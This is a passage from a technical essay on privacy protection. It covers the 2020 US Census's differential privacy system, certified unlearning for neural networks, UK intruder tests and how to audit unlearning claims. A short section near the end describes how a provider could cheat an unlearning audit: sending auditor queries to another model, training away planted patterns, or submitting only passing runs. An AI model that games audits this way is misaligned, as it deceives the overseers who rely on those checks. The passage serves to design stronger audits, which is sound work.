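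Suppose an attacker wants to know which of two answers Jane Doe gave. After seeing the output, the attacker multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by how many times more likely the output is under the first. If δ is zero, this factor is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, or about 2.7 when ε is 1 and 24 million when ε is 17.

| Attacker's belief before the release | Highest possible belief after it, ε = 1 | Highest possible belief after it, ε = 17 |
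|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 73% | 99.999996% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.9996% |
| 1 in a million | 2.7 in a million | 96% |

These are upper bounds, and an attacker may fall far short of them. They hold even if the attacker knows everyone else's answers, and no later processing of the output can raise them. They do not cover inferences that the tables would support regardless of what Jane's own record said, such as her probable race.

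### Adding up privacy loss

If Jane's record contributes to two releases with limits of $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, the first can multiply an attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon_1}$ and the second by at most $e^{\varepsilon_2}$, so the limit for both together is $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. Computer scientists call this property composition. Abowd and Hawes compare the accounts of these limits to double-entry bookkeeping. The Bureau has to keep the accounts for the 2020 Census for 72 years, until the National Archives opens the confidential records on 1 April 2092.

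Simply adding the ε values overstates the loss, because the noise is very unlikely to be at its most revealing in every release. The Bureau therefore kept its accounts in another unit, ρ (rho), which also adds up across releases. A standard formula converts the total to ε for a chosen δ:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Suppose a developer publishes 12 versions of a model, each with a ρ of 0.02, and sets δ at $10^{-10}$. Each version has an ε of about 1.4. Adding the 12 ε values gives a total ε of 16.5, but adding the ρ values first and converting the sum gives 4.9.

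### How the 2020 system made its tables

The Bureau adopted differential privacy after its staff had reconstructed records from the 2010 tables. For the redistricting tables, which states use to draw voting districts, its TopDown Algorithm worked in five steps:

1. The software counts the people with each possible combination of characteristics. There are 2,016 combinations of race, ethnicity, voting age and type of residence, and 5.9 million blocks where people might live.
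2. It adds random whole numbers to the counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, groups of blocks and single blocks. The numbers follow a bell curve centred on zero.
3. It corrects the national counts so that none is negative and they all agree with one another.
4. It corrects the state counts in the same way, while making them add up to the national counts, and then repeats this at each lower level.
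5. It turns the corrected block counts into a file with one record per person, from which the Bureau makes the published tables.

The Bureau measured every geographic level separately, which made large areas relatively more accurate than small ones. If it had added noise only to the block counts and summed blocks to get larger areas, a typical error of 1.4 in each count would have produced a typical error of about 140 in a total over 10,000 blocks.

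The Bureau's managers decided how to share the privacy budget among the levels. In a trial version from April 2021, the shares for data about people were as follows:

| Level | Share of the budget |
|---|---|
| Nation | 5% |
| States | 15% |
| Counties | 8% |
| Tracts | 5% |
| Groups of blocks | 17% |
| Blocks | 51% |

Changing one person's record lowers one count by one and raises another by one, so allocating a privacy budget of ρ to a set of counts requires noise with a variance of $1/\rho$. In the trial, each county's total population received 2.5% of a budget of 1.05, which gives a typical error of about six people before correction. The detailed block counts received 49%, for a typical error of 1.4. An error of six hardly matters in a county of 20,000, but an error of 1.4 matters a great deal in a block where nearly all of the 2,016 counts are zero.

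Three invented blocks show how the correction works. The software has already settled on 31 people for the group of blocks:

| | Block A | Block B | Block C | Group of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 25 | 4 | 1 | 30 |
| After adding noise | 27 | 6 | −3 | 31 |
| After correction | 26 | 5 | 0 | 31 |

Raising the −3 to zero makes the blocks add up to 33, so the software takes one person from each of the others. This correction biases the results. When the true count is zero, negative errors are raised to zero and positive ones stay, so empty categories gain people on average. Fuller categories lose people because the totals must agree.

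The Census Bureau adds no noise to each state's population, the number of homes on each block, or the number and type of occupied institutions there, such as prisons and dormitories, so the privacy guarantee does not cover these figures. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of how the noise affects redistricting, describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as "poorly understood".

The Census Bureau raised its ε repeatedly. It used 0.25 in a 2018 test. Its first four trial releases based on 2010 data used 4.0 for data about people, and the April 2021 trial used 10.3, according to *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (Census Bureau, 2021). In June 2021 the Census Bureau (2021) announced final values of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing, or 19.61 in total. The increase from 10.3 to 17.14 raises the upper bound on an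 attacker's odds about 930-fold.

These values assume a δ of $10^{-10}$. The final ρ was 2.63 for people and housing together, which the formula above converts to an ε of 18.2 at that δ and 13.6 at a δ of $10^{-5}$. The Bureau later used more of its privacy budget on a larger file with over 7.5 billion statistics, so 19.61 is not the total ε for the 2020 Census.

### Tests against swapping and suppression

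In their study of the 2010 attack, Abowd and colleagues also applied the 2020 system to the 2010 records and attacked the results. They also attacked versions of the records in which 5% or 50% of all homes had been swapped. The table shows results for the 3.4 million people who were easiest to expose, when the attacker had accurate names, addresses, sexes and ages.

| Protection | Claimed matches | Correct matches | Precision |
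|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95% |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97% |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 78% |
| The 2020 system | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 22% |

Proportional guessing had a precision of 20%, close to the attacker's 22% under the 2020 system. With 50% of homes swapped, the attacker was still correct about three times in four, and most statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 system.

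The result for 5% swapping is less informative because the experiment did not concentrate on small blocks, as the 2010 method did. A targeted 5% might have protected these people better. The noise in the 2020 system protects small blocks most without targeting them. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, only 8% of reconstructed records matched the true ones, compared with 76% in blocks with 1,000 or more. With the 2010 method, the figures were 74% and 92%.

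Abowd and colleagues also rejected a return to the 1980 suppression rules, which would have withheld most of the block tables that states need. Those rules included no complementary suppressions, so readers might still have worked out some of the withheld numbers.

### Disputes over small areas and priorities

According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, users of the trial tables found significant distortions in the figures for small areas and for race and ethnicity. The Bureau then required that, in at least 95% of areas with 500 or more people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group be within five percentage points of the true figure. This target did not cover a typical block, which had 56 residents.

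The Bureau replied that it could not make block figures nearly perfect without defeating the system's purpose. It also sees blocks mainly as pieces that users combine into larger areas. It spent most of the final increase in ε on groups of blocks and larger areas, and rearranged its geography so that tribal areas and towns needed fewer noisy pieces. These answers are reasonable for someone drawing a district of 50,000 people, but not for a village that needs to know how many children live there.

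*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023), an outside assessment, found that the new system was about as accurate overall as swapping, though errors could be relatively large in places with few residents. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supported the Bureau's aim but concluded that the system had substantially delayed the results, reduced the amount of data available and lowered the quality of some of it.

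Another complaint was that the Bureau had first looked for the smallest budget that would meet the redistricting target, which made county and tract figures worse. Demographers need those figures for population estimates, and school districts need children's exact ages. The Bureau also increased the budget for these uses, but it had already fixed the redistricting tables, which limited how much it could improve later ones.

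The Census Bureau's decision to protect people and homes separately also produced mismatched counts. A small block's tables could show 30 residents and two occupied homes, because the noise in one count is independent of the noise in the other. The Bureau describes such mismatches as an intentional result of the protection, and it reduced but did not eliminate them. For sparsely populated areas, it advises against dividing residents by occupied homes to get an average household size.

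### Is an ε of 17 pointless?

The demographer Steven Ruggles, who had criticised the Bureau's reconstruction experiment, said an ε that high would offer little privacy. The Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool* quotes him as saying that the inventors of differential privacy regard such a value as "pointless". When the Bureau announced its settings, Ron Jarmin, then its acting director, said they struck the best balance between useful statistics and confidentiality.

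The table of odds shows that 17 is a very weak formal guarantee. But an attacker reaches the ceiling only if the noise takes values that almost never occur. With bell-curve noise, the natural logarithm of the factor by which an attacker's odds change has mean ρ and variance 2ρ. With the Bureau's ρ of 2.63, the typical factor is $e^{2.63}$, or about 14. This applies to an attacker who knows every other record, sees all the noisy counts and must decide between two versions of Jane's record. Even odds would typically become 14 to 1, or 93%, which is not strong protection. A belief of one in a million would become only 14 in a million.

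Most attackers know far less than this imaginary one, which helps explain why the simulated attack did little better than guessing. But that test covers only one kind of attack, and Ruggles is right that the formal limit would permit much worse results.

### What a certificate of unlearning compares

Certified unlearning applies the same inequality to models. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, call an unlearning method $U$ certified if some reference procedure $\bar{A}$, which sees only the retain set, satisfies

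$$\Pr[U(A(D),D_r,D_f)\in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{A}(D_r)\in E]+\delta$$

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged, for every set of models $E$. The certificate therefore limits how well anyone who examines the unlearned model, including its parameters, can tell whether it came from a process that used the forget set.

The reference procedure can be ordinary retraining, or retraining followed by the unlearning method with nothing to delete. Koloskova and colleagues mainly use the second, which is easier to satisfy because both models receive the same noise. Satisfying it does not show that the unlearned model behaves like an ordinary retrained one, so anyone relying on a certificate should ask which reference the developer used.

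A certificate also does not show whether the model still works. Mu and Klabjan (2024) note in *Rewind-to-Delete* that a method could satisfy the inequality by ignoring the data and choosing all the parameters at random.

### Noisy fine-tuning

The crudest certified method adds noise to the finished model once. The developer first shrinks the parameter vector, if necessary, so that its length is at most $C_0$. For an ε of 1 and a δ of $10^{-5}$, the standard formula requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about $9.7\,C_0$ to every parameter. In a network with 20,000 parameters, the typical parameter is at most about $C_0/141$, so the noise is more than a thousand times larger.

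Koloskova and colleagues spread the noise over many small training steps:

1. The developer limits the length of the parameter vector to $C_0$, as before.
2. The developer computes a training step from a batch of retained data only, and limits the length of its gradient $g_t$ to $C_1$.
3. The developer takes the step, pulls the parameters slightly towards zero and adds fresh noise $\xi$:
$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \gamma\big(\mathrm{clip}(g_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big) + \xi_{t+1}.$$
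4. After enough steps to reach the chosen ε and δ, the developer trains the model normally on the retained data, without noise.

Here $\gamma$ is the step size and $\lambda$ the strength of the pull. To see why this works, suppose we run the procedure from both the original model and a retrained one. The starting points are at most $2C_0$ apart, and the limit on the gradients keeps the runs from drifting apart quickly. Each step adds noise that blurs the remaining difference, and no step uses the deleted data.

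Earlier proofs required a smooth loss, one whose slope changes gradually, and often a known bound on how fast the slope changes. This proof requires neither, and it applies however the original model was trained. It does require the developer to have the retained data and to use plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, during the noisy steps.

Koloskova and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a network of only 20,000 parameters. They deleted a random 10% of the images, with an ε of 1 and a δ of $10^{-5}$, and counted the passes through the retained data that each method needed:

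| Target accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Noisy fine-tuning saved 33% of the passes at the lowest accuracy target, 44% at the middle one and 23% at the highest, but even the highest target, 50%, is low for this dataset. In the run that Koloskova and colleagues illustrate, each of the 30 noisy steps halved the parameters before adding noise, which leaves about a billionth of their original values. The model can therefore have kept very little useful information, although they suggest that such information is why it recovered quickly. Part of the saving may come from starting with random parameters of a more suitable size, which would also explain why adding noise once beat retraining.

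In a more realistic test, they took a network trained on public photographs, replaced its last layer with three new ones, and applied training and unlearning only to those. Noisy fine-tuning needed 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy on a harder task with 100 classes, compared with 34 for retraining. They acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of parameters grows. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to limit the loss of accuracy by adding noise to different parts of the parameter space in turn.

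### Rewinding to an earlier checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan's method returns to a copy of the model from an earlier point in training:

1. The developer trains the model for $T$ steps, saves a copy from $K$ steps before the end, and adds noise to the finished model before using it.
2. After a deletion request, the developer goes back to the saved copy and takes $K$ new steps on the retained data alone.
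3. The developer adds noise again and uses the result.

The saved copy still contains some influence from the deleted data, and the noise has to hide it. For $m$ deleted records out of $n$, the standard deviation must be

$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\varepsilon},\qquad h(K)=\left(\Big(1+\tfrac{\eta Ln}{n-m}\Big)^{T-K}-1\right)(1+\eta L)^K.$$

Here $G$ is the largest possible gradient, $L$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and $\eta$ is the size of a training step. The term $h(K)$ shows how much noise the developer can avoid by rewinding further. The table gives its value when $\eta L$ is 0.01 and the deletions are a tiny part of the data:

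| Share of training repeated | $h(K)$ after 100 training steps | $h(K)$ after 1,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 20,958 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 20,814 |
| 90% | 0.26 | 13,210 |
| 99% | 0.03 | 1,985 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

Repeating half the steps of a short training run greatly reduces the noise required. But a long run requires far more noise, even when 99% of its steps are repeated, than a short run does without any rewinding. The proof is therefore of little use to a developer whose model took many thousands of steps to train.

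The proof also assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, that $G$ and $L$ are finite, and that ε is at most 1. In their experiments, Mu and Klabjan used large batches instead to save computation, estimated $G$ and $L$ by sampling, and in the main comparisons fixed the noise at 0.01 for all certified methods. The results are therefore evidence of how the method performs, but the proof does not strictly cover them.

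The tests resembled real requests more closely than most, because they removed all the data of chosen people. In one, Mu and Klabjan trained a model to label photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female, then removed a few of the celebrities. A membership attack that compares the models before and after deletion had an AUC of 0.81 against exact retraining and 0.68 against a model that had repeated about 37% of its training. The noise evidently hid some of the difference that exact retraining reveals. It also reduced the model's AUC on new photographs from 0.98 to 0.95.

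### Deleting a group and protecting one person

A developer who trains with differential privacy can ignore one person's deletion request, but not a request from a large group. If the model is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for one record, the standard guarantee for a group of $k$ is

$$\big(k\varepsilon,\; k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta\big).$$

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 10% of the training data was 5,000 images. A group ε of 1 for all of them would require an ε of 0.0002 for each image, and therefore an enormous amount of noise. Koloskova and colleagues tried this approach on the task with 100 classes, using a much weaker group ε of 50. The model never exceeded 20% accuracy, while noisy fine-tuning reached 60% with an ε of 1.

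Certified unlearning needs less noise than differential privacy because it has to hide only the forget set and can treat everything else as if it were public. Its guarantee therefore covers only the people whose data the developer deletes, whereas differential privacy covers everyone in the data, including people who never make a request. Unlearning sometimes exposes people whose data is retained, and the certificate does not protect them.

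### Language models trained on protected data

One proposal combines the two approaches by protecting the data before training. Josep Domingo-Ferrer, co-author of the 2018 review of disclosure control, worked on two versions of it in 2025, *DP2Unlearning* and *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*. The developer trains a base model under differential privacy, saves a copy, and fine-tunes the model on the original data for everyday use. After a deletion request, the developer fine-tunes the protected copy on only the retained data.

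The deleted records can then influence the result only through the protected copy, whose ε limits their effect. *DP2Unlearning* reported performance similar to exact retraining with about half the computation. The second paper also allows k-anonymity as the protection for the base model, which brings back the problem of choosing quasi-identifiers. Both methods require the developer to plan for deletion before training.

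Training under differential privacy usually means limiting how far each example can move the parameters at every step, adding noise to the step, and totaling the privacy loss over the whole run. Google used this method for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025, which it described as the largest open model trained this way from scratch. VaultGemma's ε is at most 2, with a δ of about $10^{-10}$. Google judged it about as capable as models trained without differential privacy roughly five years earlier.

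That ε protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages of text. If Alice's address appears in five such sequences, the group formula gives an ε of 10 and a δ of about 0.00001. If it appears in ten, the formula gives an ε of 20 and a δ of about 0.5, which is no meaningful guarantee. More careful accounting would improve these figures, but her protection would still weaken as her address appeared in more sequences.

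### A formal ε for a frontier model

These methods cannot give a whole frontier model a small ε for every person in its training data. One model trained with differential privacy lagged about five years behind ordinary models, and its guarantee covers passages rather than people. The certified methods above were tested on networks far smaller than any commercial language model, and they saved little computation when the target accuracy was high.

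A formal guarantee is more realistic for a limited stage of training. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a general model on its patients' notes. It knows which notes belong to whom, and it could train or certify only the layers that learned from them, as Koloskova and colleagues did with their three new layers. But this works only if the notes were not in the general model's training data. The guarantee wouldn't help Alice if her address was in the web text used to train the general model.

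Even a large ε is worth publishing, provided the developer doesn't present it as strong protection. Along with its ε, the Bureau published how much noise it added and where, so outsiders can calculate typical and worst-case privacy losses and account for later releases. They could not do this for swapping, because the Bureau kept the swapping rate secret. The developer also has to state δ and what counts as one record, since an ε of 2 per passage may protect Alice less than an ε of 17 per person.

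## Testing a protection by attacking it

A privacy proof applies only when its assumptions are true, and swapping and most unlearning algorithms have no proof. Agencies therefore also test protections by attacking them, using software or people who try to recognise someone in the tables.

### Re-testing old protections at the Census Bureau

Abowd and colleagues argue that an agency has to test each method while designing it, and again later as attackers gain better data and software. They compare these later checks with penetration testing, in which an organisation has people try to break into its computers. The attack on the 2010 tables came out of one such check. Bureau staff ran it with researchers from universities and Galois, a technology company. They simulated an attacker with poor data and one with accurate data, and checked the matches against the confidential answers.

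The protection of the 2010 census tables was judged by comparing the attack with guessing and by applying the Census Bureau's own rules, which required more than swapping to protect published records. The Bureau attacked the tables only after publishing them, although the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had predicted reconstruction attacks in 2003. The results are a minimum estimate of the risk, because the attack used only some of the tables and did not try to undo the swaps. An attack can prove that a protection has a weakness, but if it fails, a different attack might still succeed.

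### Eighteen intruders at the Office for National Statistics

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) attacked its 2011 census tables before publishing them. A legal dispute had shown why it needed practical evidence about whether people could be identified. In 2005 the ProLife Alliance, a campaign group, asked the Department of Health for figures on abortions for certain abnormalities, and the department withheld counts below ten. In 2011 the High Court decided that the detailed figures were not personal data. A key reason, according to *Intruder Testing on the 2011 UK Census* (Tudor, Cornish and Spicer, 2013), was that the department had no practical evidence that anyone could identify the people counted.

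The ONS recruited 18 intruders from among its staff and contractors, because anyone who saw the unpublished tables needed security clearance. Only two had much experience of disclosure control. Each received some of 89 of the riskiest tables, for an area they had chosen, often their own neighbourhood. They had one laptop with the tables, another with internet access, and up to £50 for websites that sell personal details. In sessions of about three and a half hours, they wrote down the name and address of each person they thought they had found, the table cell, and how confident they were.

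Tudor and colleagues checked each claim in five steps:

1. They noted the table and cell.
2. They found the records behind that cell in the swapped file.
3. They noted the number of the census form each record came from.
4. They retrieved the scanned image of that form.
5. They compared the name and address on it with the intruder's claim.

The UK's census authorities had agreed to publish counts of one if there was "sufficient uncertainty" about whether they were true. Tudor and colleagues took this to mean that, at a minimum, most claims should be wrong. The intruders made more than 50 claims, and about 45% were right.

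| Intruder's confidence | Claims that were right |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | 47% |
| 60% to 79% | 67% |
| 40% to 59% | 38% |
| 20% to 39% | 11% |
| Below 20% | None |

The tables met the standard overall, but not for claims that intruders made with 60% to 79% confidence, two-thirds of which were right. With so few claims in each confidence band, this may be due to chance. Intruders were right 61% of the time about themselves or their families and 36% of the time about neighbours. Some were wrong about themselves because they had forgotten what they had put on the form. Only one claim started from information found online about a stranger, and it was wrong. Very few intruders learned anything new about the people they had identified.

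Two decisions made the result look better than it might have. Tudor and colleagues counted a claim about a neighbour as wrong if the ONS had swapped that household for a similar one, even if everything the cell showed about the neighbour was true. They also left out most tables that closely resembled others, which reduced the scope for subtracting one from another. More importantly, the intruders worked by hand. The US attack defeated a similar kind of swapping by solving thousands of equations together, which the intruders could not have done in an afternoon with a laptop and £50. The ONS test is good evidence about the risk from curious neighbours and relatives, but not from an attacker with software.

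The intruder test was still useful because it showed that intruders relied mostly on tables of age and sex, and the ONS gave such tables priority when it reviewed their design before publication. The ONS repeated the test for the 2021 census. The UK Data Service's *Disclosure Control for Census 2021* (2023) reports that most intruders failed, but that their attempts confirmed a risk in detailed categories for small areas. Officials also use intruder tests outside the census. The Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* suggests them for surveys linked to administrative records, and its guidance on tables notes that officials often use them to check freedom of information requests for a single figure.

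### The motivated intruder

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations that release anonymised data to consider a "motivated intruder". Its guidance, *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, describes this intruder as a reasonably competent person who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder can use the internet, libraries, public records and AI chatbots, question people who know the person, and advertise for information. The ICO suggests imagining an investigative journalist, a stalker or an estranged partner. For valuable data, such as financial records, an organisation should also consider intruders who have specialist equipment or are willing to break the law. The guidance has been under review since a change in the law in June 2025.

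An organisation can run the test itself or bring in outsiders. The ICO sets no procedure for checking matches and does not say what rate of successful attacks means the protection has failed. The organisation must judge whether the chance of identification is "sufficiently remote". A correct guess does not count as disclosure unless the intruder can be reasonably certain that the data is about one person and not another. In the ICO's example, a bicycle-hire company publishes slightly altered distances for each bike. Someone who knows a keen cyclist may guess which bike they rode, but cannot be reasonably certain because many bikes have similar totals.

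This rule resembles the Census Bureau's comparison with guessing, but it could be too lenient for a chatbot. Suppose a model gives Alice's real address in a third of its answers and one of two invented addresses in the rest. An estranged partner could not be certain which was real, but could visit all three in a day. An unlearning test should therefore measure how much a model narrows the search, as well as how often someone can be sure of the answer.

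The ICO also expects organisations to repeat the assessment when circumstances change. In one of its examples, a public authority releases figures about people on a programme each year for three years, then refuses in the fourth because the risk of identification has risen, even though the form of the figures has not changed. Fewer people are taking part, a widely reported event has given outsiders a reason to identify them, and press coverage has made that easier.

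### From correct guesses to a lower bound on ε

An intruder test gives the share of claims that were right, which does not show whether a stated ε is true. An audit can test ε directly by measuring how well someone can guess which data a developer deleted. The simplest version uses two batches of records, A and B:

1. The auditor flips a coin to choose one of the batches.
2. The developer trains a model with the chosen batch and then unlearns it. The other batch is never used.
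3. The auditor, who no longer knows the result of the coin flip, questions the unlearned model and guesses which batch it was.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new coin flip and a new model each time.

If unlearning leaves no trace, the auditor will be right half the time. A certificate limits how much better the auditor can do. It guarantees that each of the two possible models is within ε of the same reference model, which trained on neither batch, so the two are within 2ε of each other. If δ is zero, questioning the model can therefore multiply even odds by at most $e^{2\varepsilon}$, and the auditor's success rate can be at most

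$$\frac{e^{2\varepsilon}}{1+e^{2\varepsilon}}.$$

An attacker's success rate can be at most 73% for an ε of 0.5 and 88% for an ε of 1. An auditor who exceeds the limit has shown that the true ε is larger than claimed. To allow for luck, the auditor uses the lower 95% confidence bound on the success rate.

| Correct guesses | Lowest plausible success rate | ε is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 51% | 0.03 |
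| 90 of 100 | 84% | 0.8 |
| 10 of 10 | 74% | 0.5 |
| 100 of 100 | 97% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.9 |

Even an auditor who is always right needs many models to prove that ε is large. Sarmasarkar and colleagues get more evidence from each model by using many batches. They train on a random half of the batches and then unlearn them, and they never train on the rest. In 50 practice runs, the auditor learns how confident a model is about each batch when the model has unlearned that batch and when it has never seen it. In the real runs, the auditor picks the batches most likely to have been unlearned and an equal number that were probably never used in training, and makes no guess about the doubtful ones. A formula then converts the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

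The auditor knows the training and unlearning procedures, the model's starting parameters and the order of the data, but can only query the finished model. Most outsiders would know less. The guarantees of the two certified methods tested still hold against such an auditor, so the extra knowledge makes the test stricter but not unfair.

### What the audit found

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested small models on two kinds of data. One model classified photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard collection with 100 classes, with about 55% accuracy. The other predicted the next character in Shakespeare's plays. The researchers treated each role in the plays as a person and drew the deletions from 33 of 300 roles. For the photographs, they drew deletions from a pool of 4,500 images, chosen either at random or mostly from classes that the retained images did not cover.

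The table gives lower bounds on ε for three methods. Retain-set fine-tuning keeps training the model on the remaining data. Forget-set ascent trains it to do worse on the deleted data, then fine-tunes it on the rest. The Hessian method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the parameters would have differed without the deleted records, corrects the parameters in one step, and adds noise.

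| Method | Images, random deletions | Images, deletions from separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Forget-set ascent | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian method | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

The proof for the Hessian method assumes a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not have a convex loss, so a developer who applied the method to one and quoted the certificate would be making a false claim. The audit exposed this problem, which is the most useful result in the study because someone who read only the proof could easily overlook the assumption.

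Another method alternated training on retained data with steps that worsened the model's predictions on deleted data. On the images from separate classes, the bound rose from 0 to 18 and then 66 as the worsening steps became less frequent, so the audit can detect less thorough unlearning. On Shakespeare, accuracy was similar in nearly every setting, so ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed such differences.

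The bound of 80 covers about 2,250 deleted images together and combines weak evidence from 3,000 guesses per model, so it does not mean that anyone can pick out each deleted photograph. By the formula, an auditor who was right about 66% of the time would reach that bound. On Shakespeare, with only 100 guesses per model, a bound of 16 requires the auditor to be right about 88% of the time, so the smaller bound goes with the more accurate guesses. Anyone who reports such a bound should also say how many guesses the auditor made and how many were right.

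### Why a bound near zero can mislead

The audit produced very small bounds for the two certified methods, noisy fine-tuning and rewinding to an earlier checkpoint. Sarmasarkar and colleagues correctly conclude that it did not falsify the methods' guarantees, but this proves little. For noisy fine-tuning, the bound was about zero at every target ε they tried, up to 100,000. A guarantee with an ε of 100,000 offers no meaningful protection, so a bound of about zero is not evidence that the guarantee is accurate. Either the method removed far more than its proof requires, or the attack was too weak to find what remained.

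The design also limited what the audit could find. For the certified methods, Sarmasarkar and colleagues divided the 4,500 images into six batches, which gives 20 ways to choose three. In 100 runs, an auditor who guessed the right three every time could be 95% confident of a success rate of at least 97%, or odds of about 33 to 1. Before seeing the model, the odds were 1 to 19. The model would therefore have multiplied the odds by about 33 × 19, or 627, which gives

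$$\varepsilon \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 627 \approx 3.2.$$

The audit of the certified methods could not have contradicted a target above 3.2, because that was the highest bound it could produce. For the uncertified methods, which the auditor attacked one image at a time, the highest possible bound was about 1,000. Part of the gap between a bound near zero and one of 80 therefore comes from the test design. Sarmasarkar and colleagues had a good reason to use large batches against the certified methods, because the auditor needed them to beat chance. Even with a maximum of 3.2, a bound near zero means that the auditor did hardly better than guessing.

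They also audited much simpler models with convex losses, which are easier to analyze mathematically. For these models, the lower bound came much closer to the claimed ε, but it stopped rising at about 10 even with 200,000 test models, and it was zero for one loss function. The auditor can evidently detect weak guarantees in some settings, but these results do not explain why it found nothing in the neural network.

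The audit also assumes that δ is zero, but both methods' certificates allow a small positive δ. Sarmasarkar and colleagues derived a version for positive δ, but it multiplies δ by the number of possible sets of guesses. With 4,500 images, that number has almost 2,000 digits, so even a δ of $10^{-10}$ makes the result meaningless. A bound above the claimed ε would still be strong evidence against a certificate, but it would not strictly disprove one that allows rare exceptions.

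The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of removal method. On Shakespeare, forget-set ascent looked almost perfect, with a bound of 0.17. Naderloui and colleagues tested a gradient ascent method on a language model with seven-token sequences from Wikipedia text. Their attack identified up to 54% of the deleted sequences while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The results do not contradict each other, because the models and data differ, but a developer who had seen only the Shakespeare result would have had no reason to suspect this weakness.

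### How a provider could cheat

Audits of this kind need the developer's cooperation, because someone has to train and unlearn many models. A dishonest or merely optimistic developer could pass without deleting anything properly. In some verification schemes, users hide a pattern in their own data that makes a model respond in a recognisable way, then check whether the response disappears after deletion. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite 2024 work by Binchi Zhang and others that found a dishonest provider can cheat such schemes.

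A provider could cheat in several ways. It could recognise the auditor's questions and send them to a different model from the one its customers use. It could find the hidden pattern and train the model to ignore it, while keeping everything else the model learned from the data. It could also unlearn the data several times with different random choices and submit only the version that passes.

A method can also be tuned to pass a test without any intention to deceive. For example, the version of SCRUB for privacy requests picks its final model by a criterion close to what a simple membership test measures, so it will tend to pass such a test whether or not the data has been removed. The more demanding per-record tests detected traces that simpler tests missed. A developer should therefore not use the same attack both to choose a model's settings and to report how well the removal worked.

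An auditor can make cheating harder by keeping the attack secret until the developer has handed over the finished model, and by mixing test records with real deletion requests. The auditor can also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameters and ask the same questions through ordinary customer accounts, to check that customers get the model that was audited. None of this detects a developer that secretly keeps the original model, because an audit only measures how much a particular model reveals.

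### A specification for an unlearning audit

The census and unlearning tests suggest what an audit should contain. It should name its attackers and what each one knows, because a model that resists one may fail against another. Four would cover most claims:

| Attacker | What they have | What the auditor counts |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger | A name, the internet and ordinary access to the chatbot | Facts the stranger gets right more often than without the model |
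| An estranged partner | Old addresses, relatives' names and answers saved before the deletion | New facts, and how far the model narrows the search |
| Someone who downloads the model | The parameters, and the means to round them or train the model further | Deleted facts that come back |
| An informed auditor | The training and unlearning procedures, and test records | The lower bound on ε, with the share of guesses that were right |

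The stranger and the partner can be real people, as in the ONS test, and using them would cost little compared with training a model. A company that has not published its parameters could leave out the downloader, but would have to repeat the audit before publishing them. If the informed auditor finds nothing, but the partner succeeds, the problem is probably data that the developer left out of the forget set, such as other people's posts about Alice.

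The auditor also needs the right answers to check the attack's guesses against. The Bureau had the confidential census file, and the ONS had the scanned forms. For scraped text, nobody has a complete list of what a model learned about Alice, so planted records are the best substitute. An auditor could invent 1,000 people with addresses and phone numbers, including some of the rare details that models memorise most strongly. Before training, the auditor flips a coin for each person, and the developer adds only the chosen ones to the data. The developer then makes the model unlearn them, and the auditor guesses which people were chosen. If no trace of them remains in the model, the auditor will be right about 500 times and almost never more than 550. One training run would be enough to detect a success rate of 60%.

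This simple test shows whether traces remain, but it is weaker than the audits by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, who needed several runs to get useful bounds for the deletion of a whole group. Those audits took 60 runs for each uncertified method and about 1,100 for noisy fine-tuning, which is unrealistic for a large model. A developer who did not plant records before training can add them later by fine-tuning, but the audit then tests whether the method removes recently learned facts, which may be easier than removing facts learned in the original training.

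Every audit should check that the attack works by running it on the original model, where it should succeed, and on a model retrained without the data, where it should fail. If the attack cannot find the planted people in the original model, failing to find them after unlearning is not evidence that the unlearning worked. The auditor should also calculate the highest bound on ε that the audit's design could produce. An audit that could never have found more than 3.2 does not support a developer's claim of an ε of 8.

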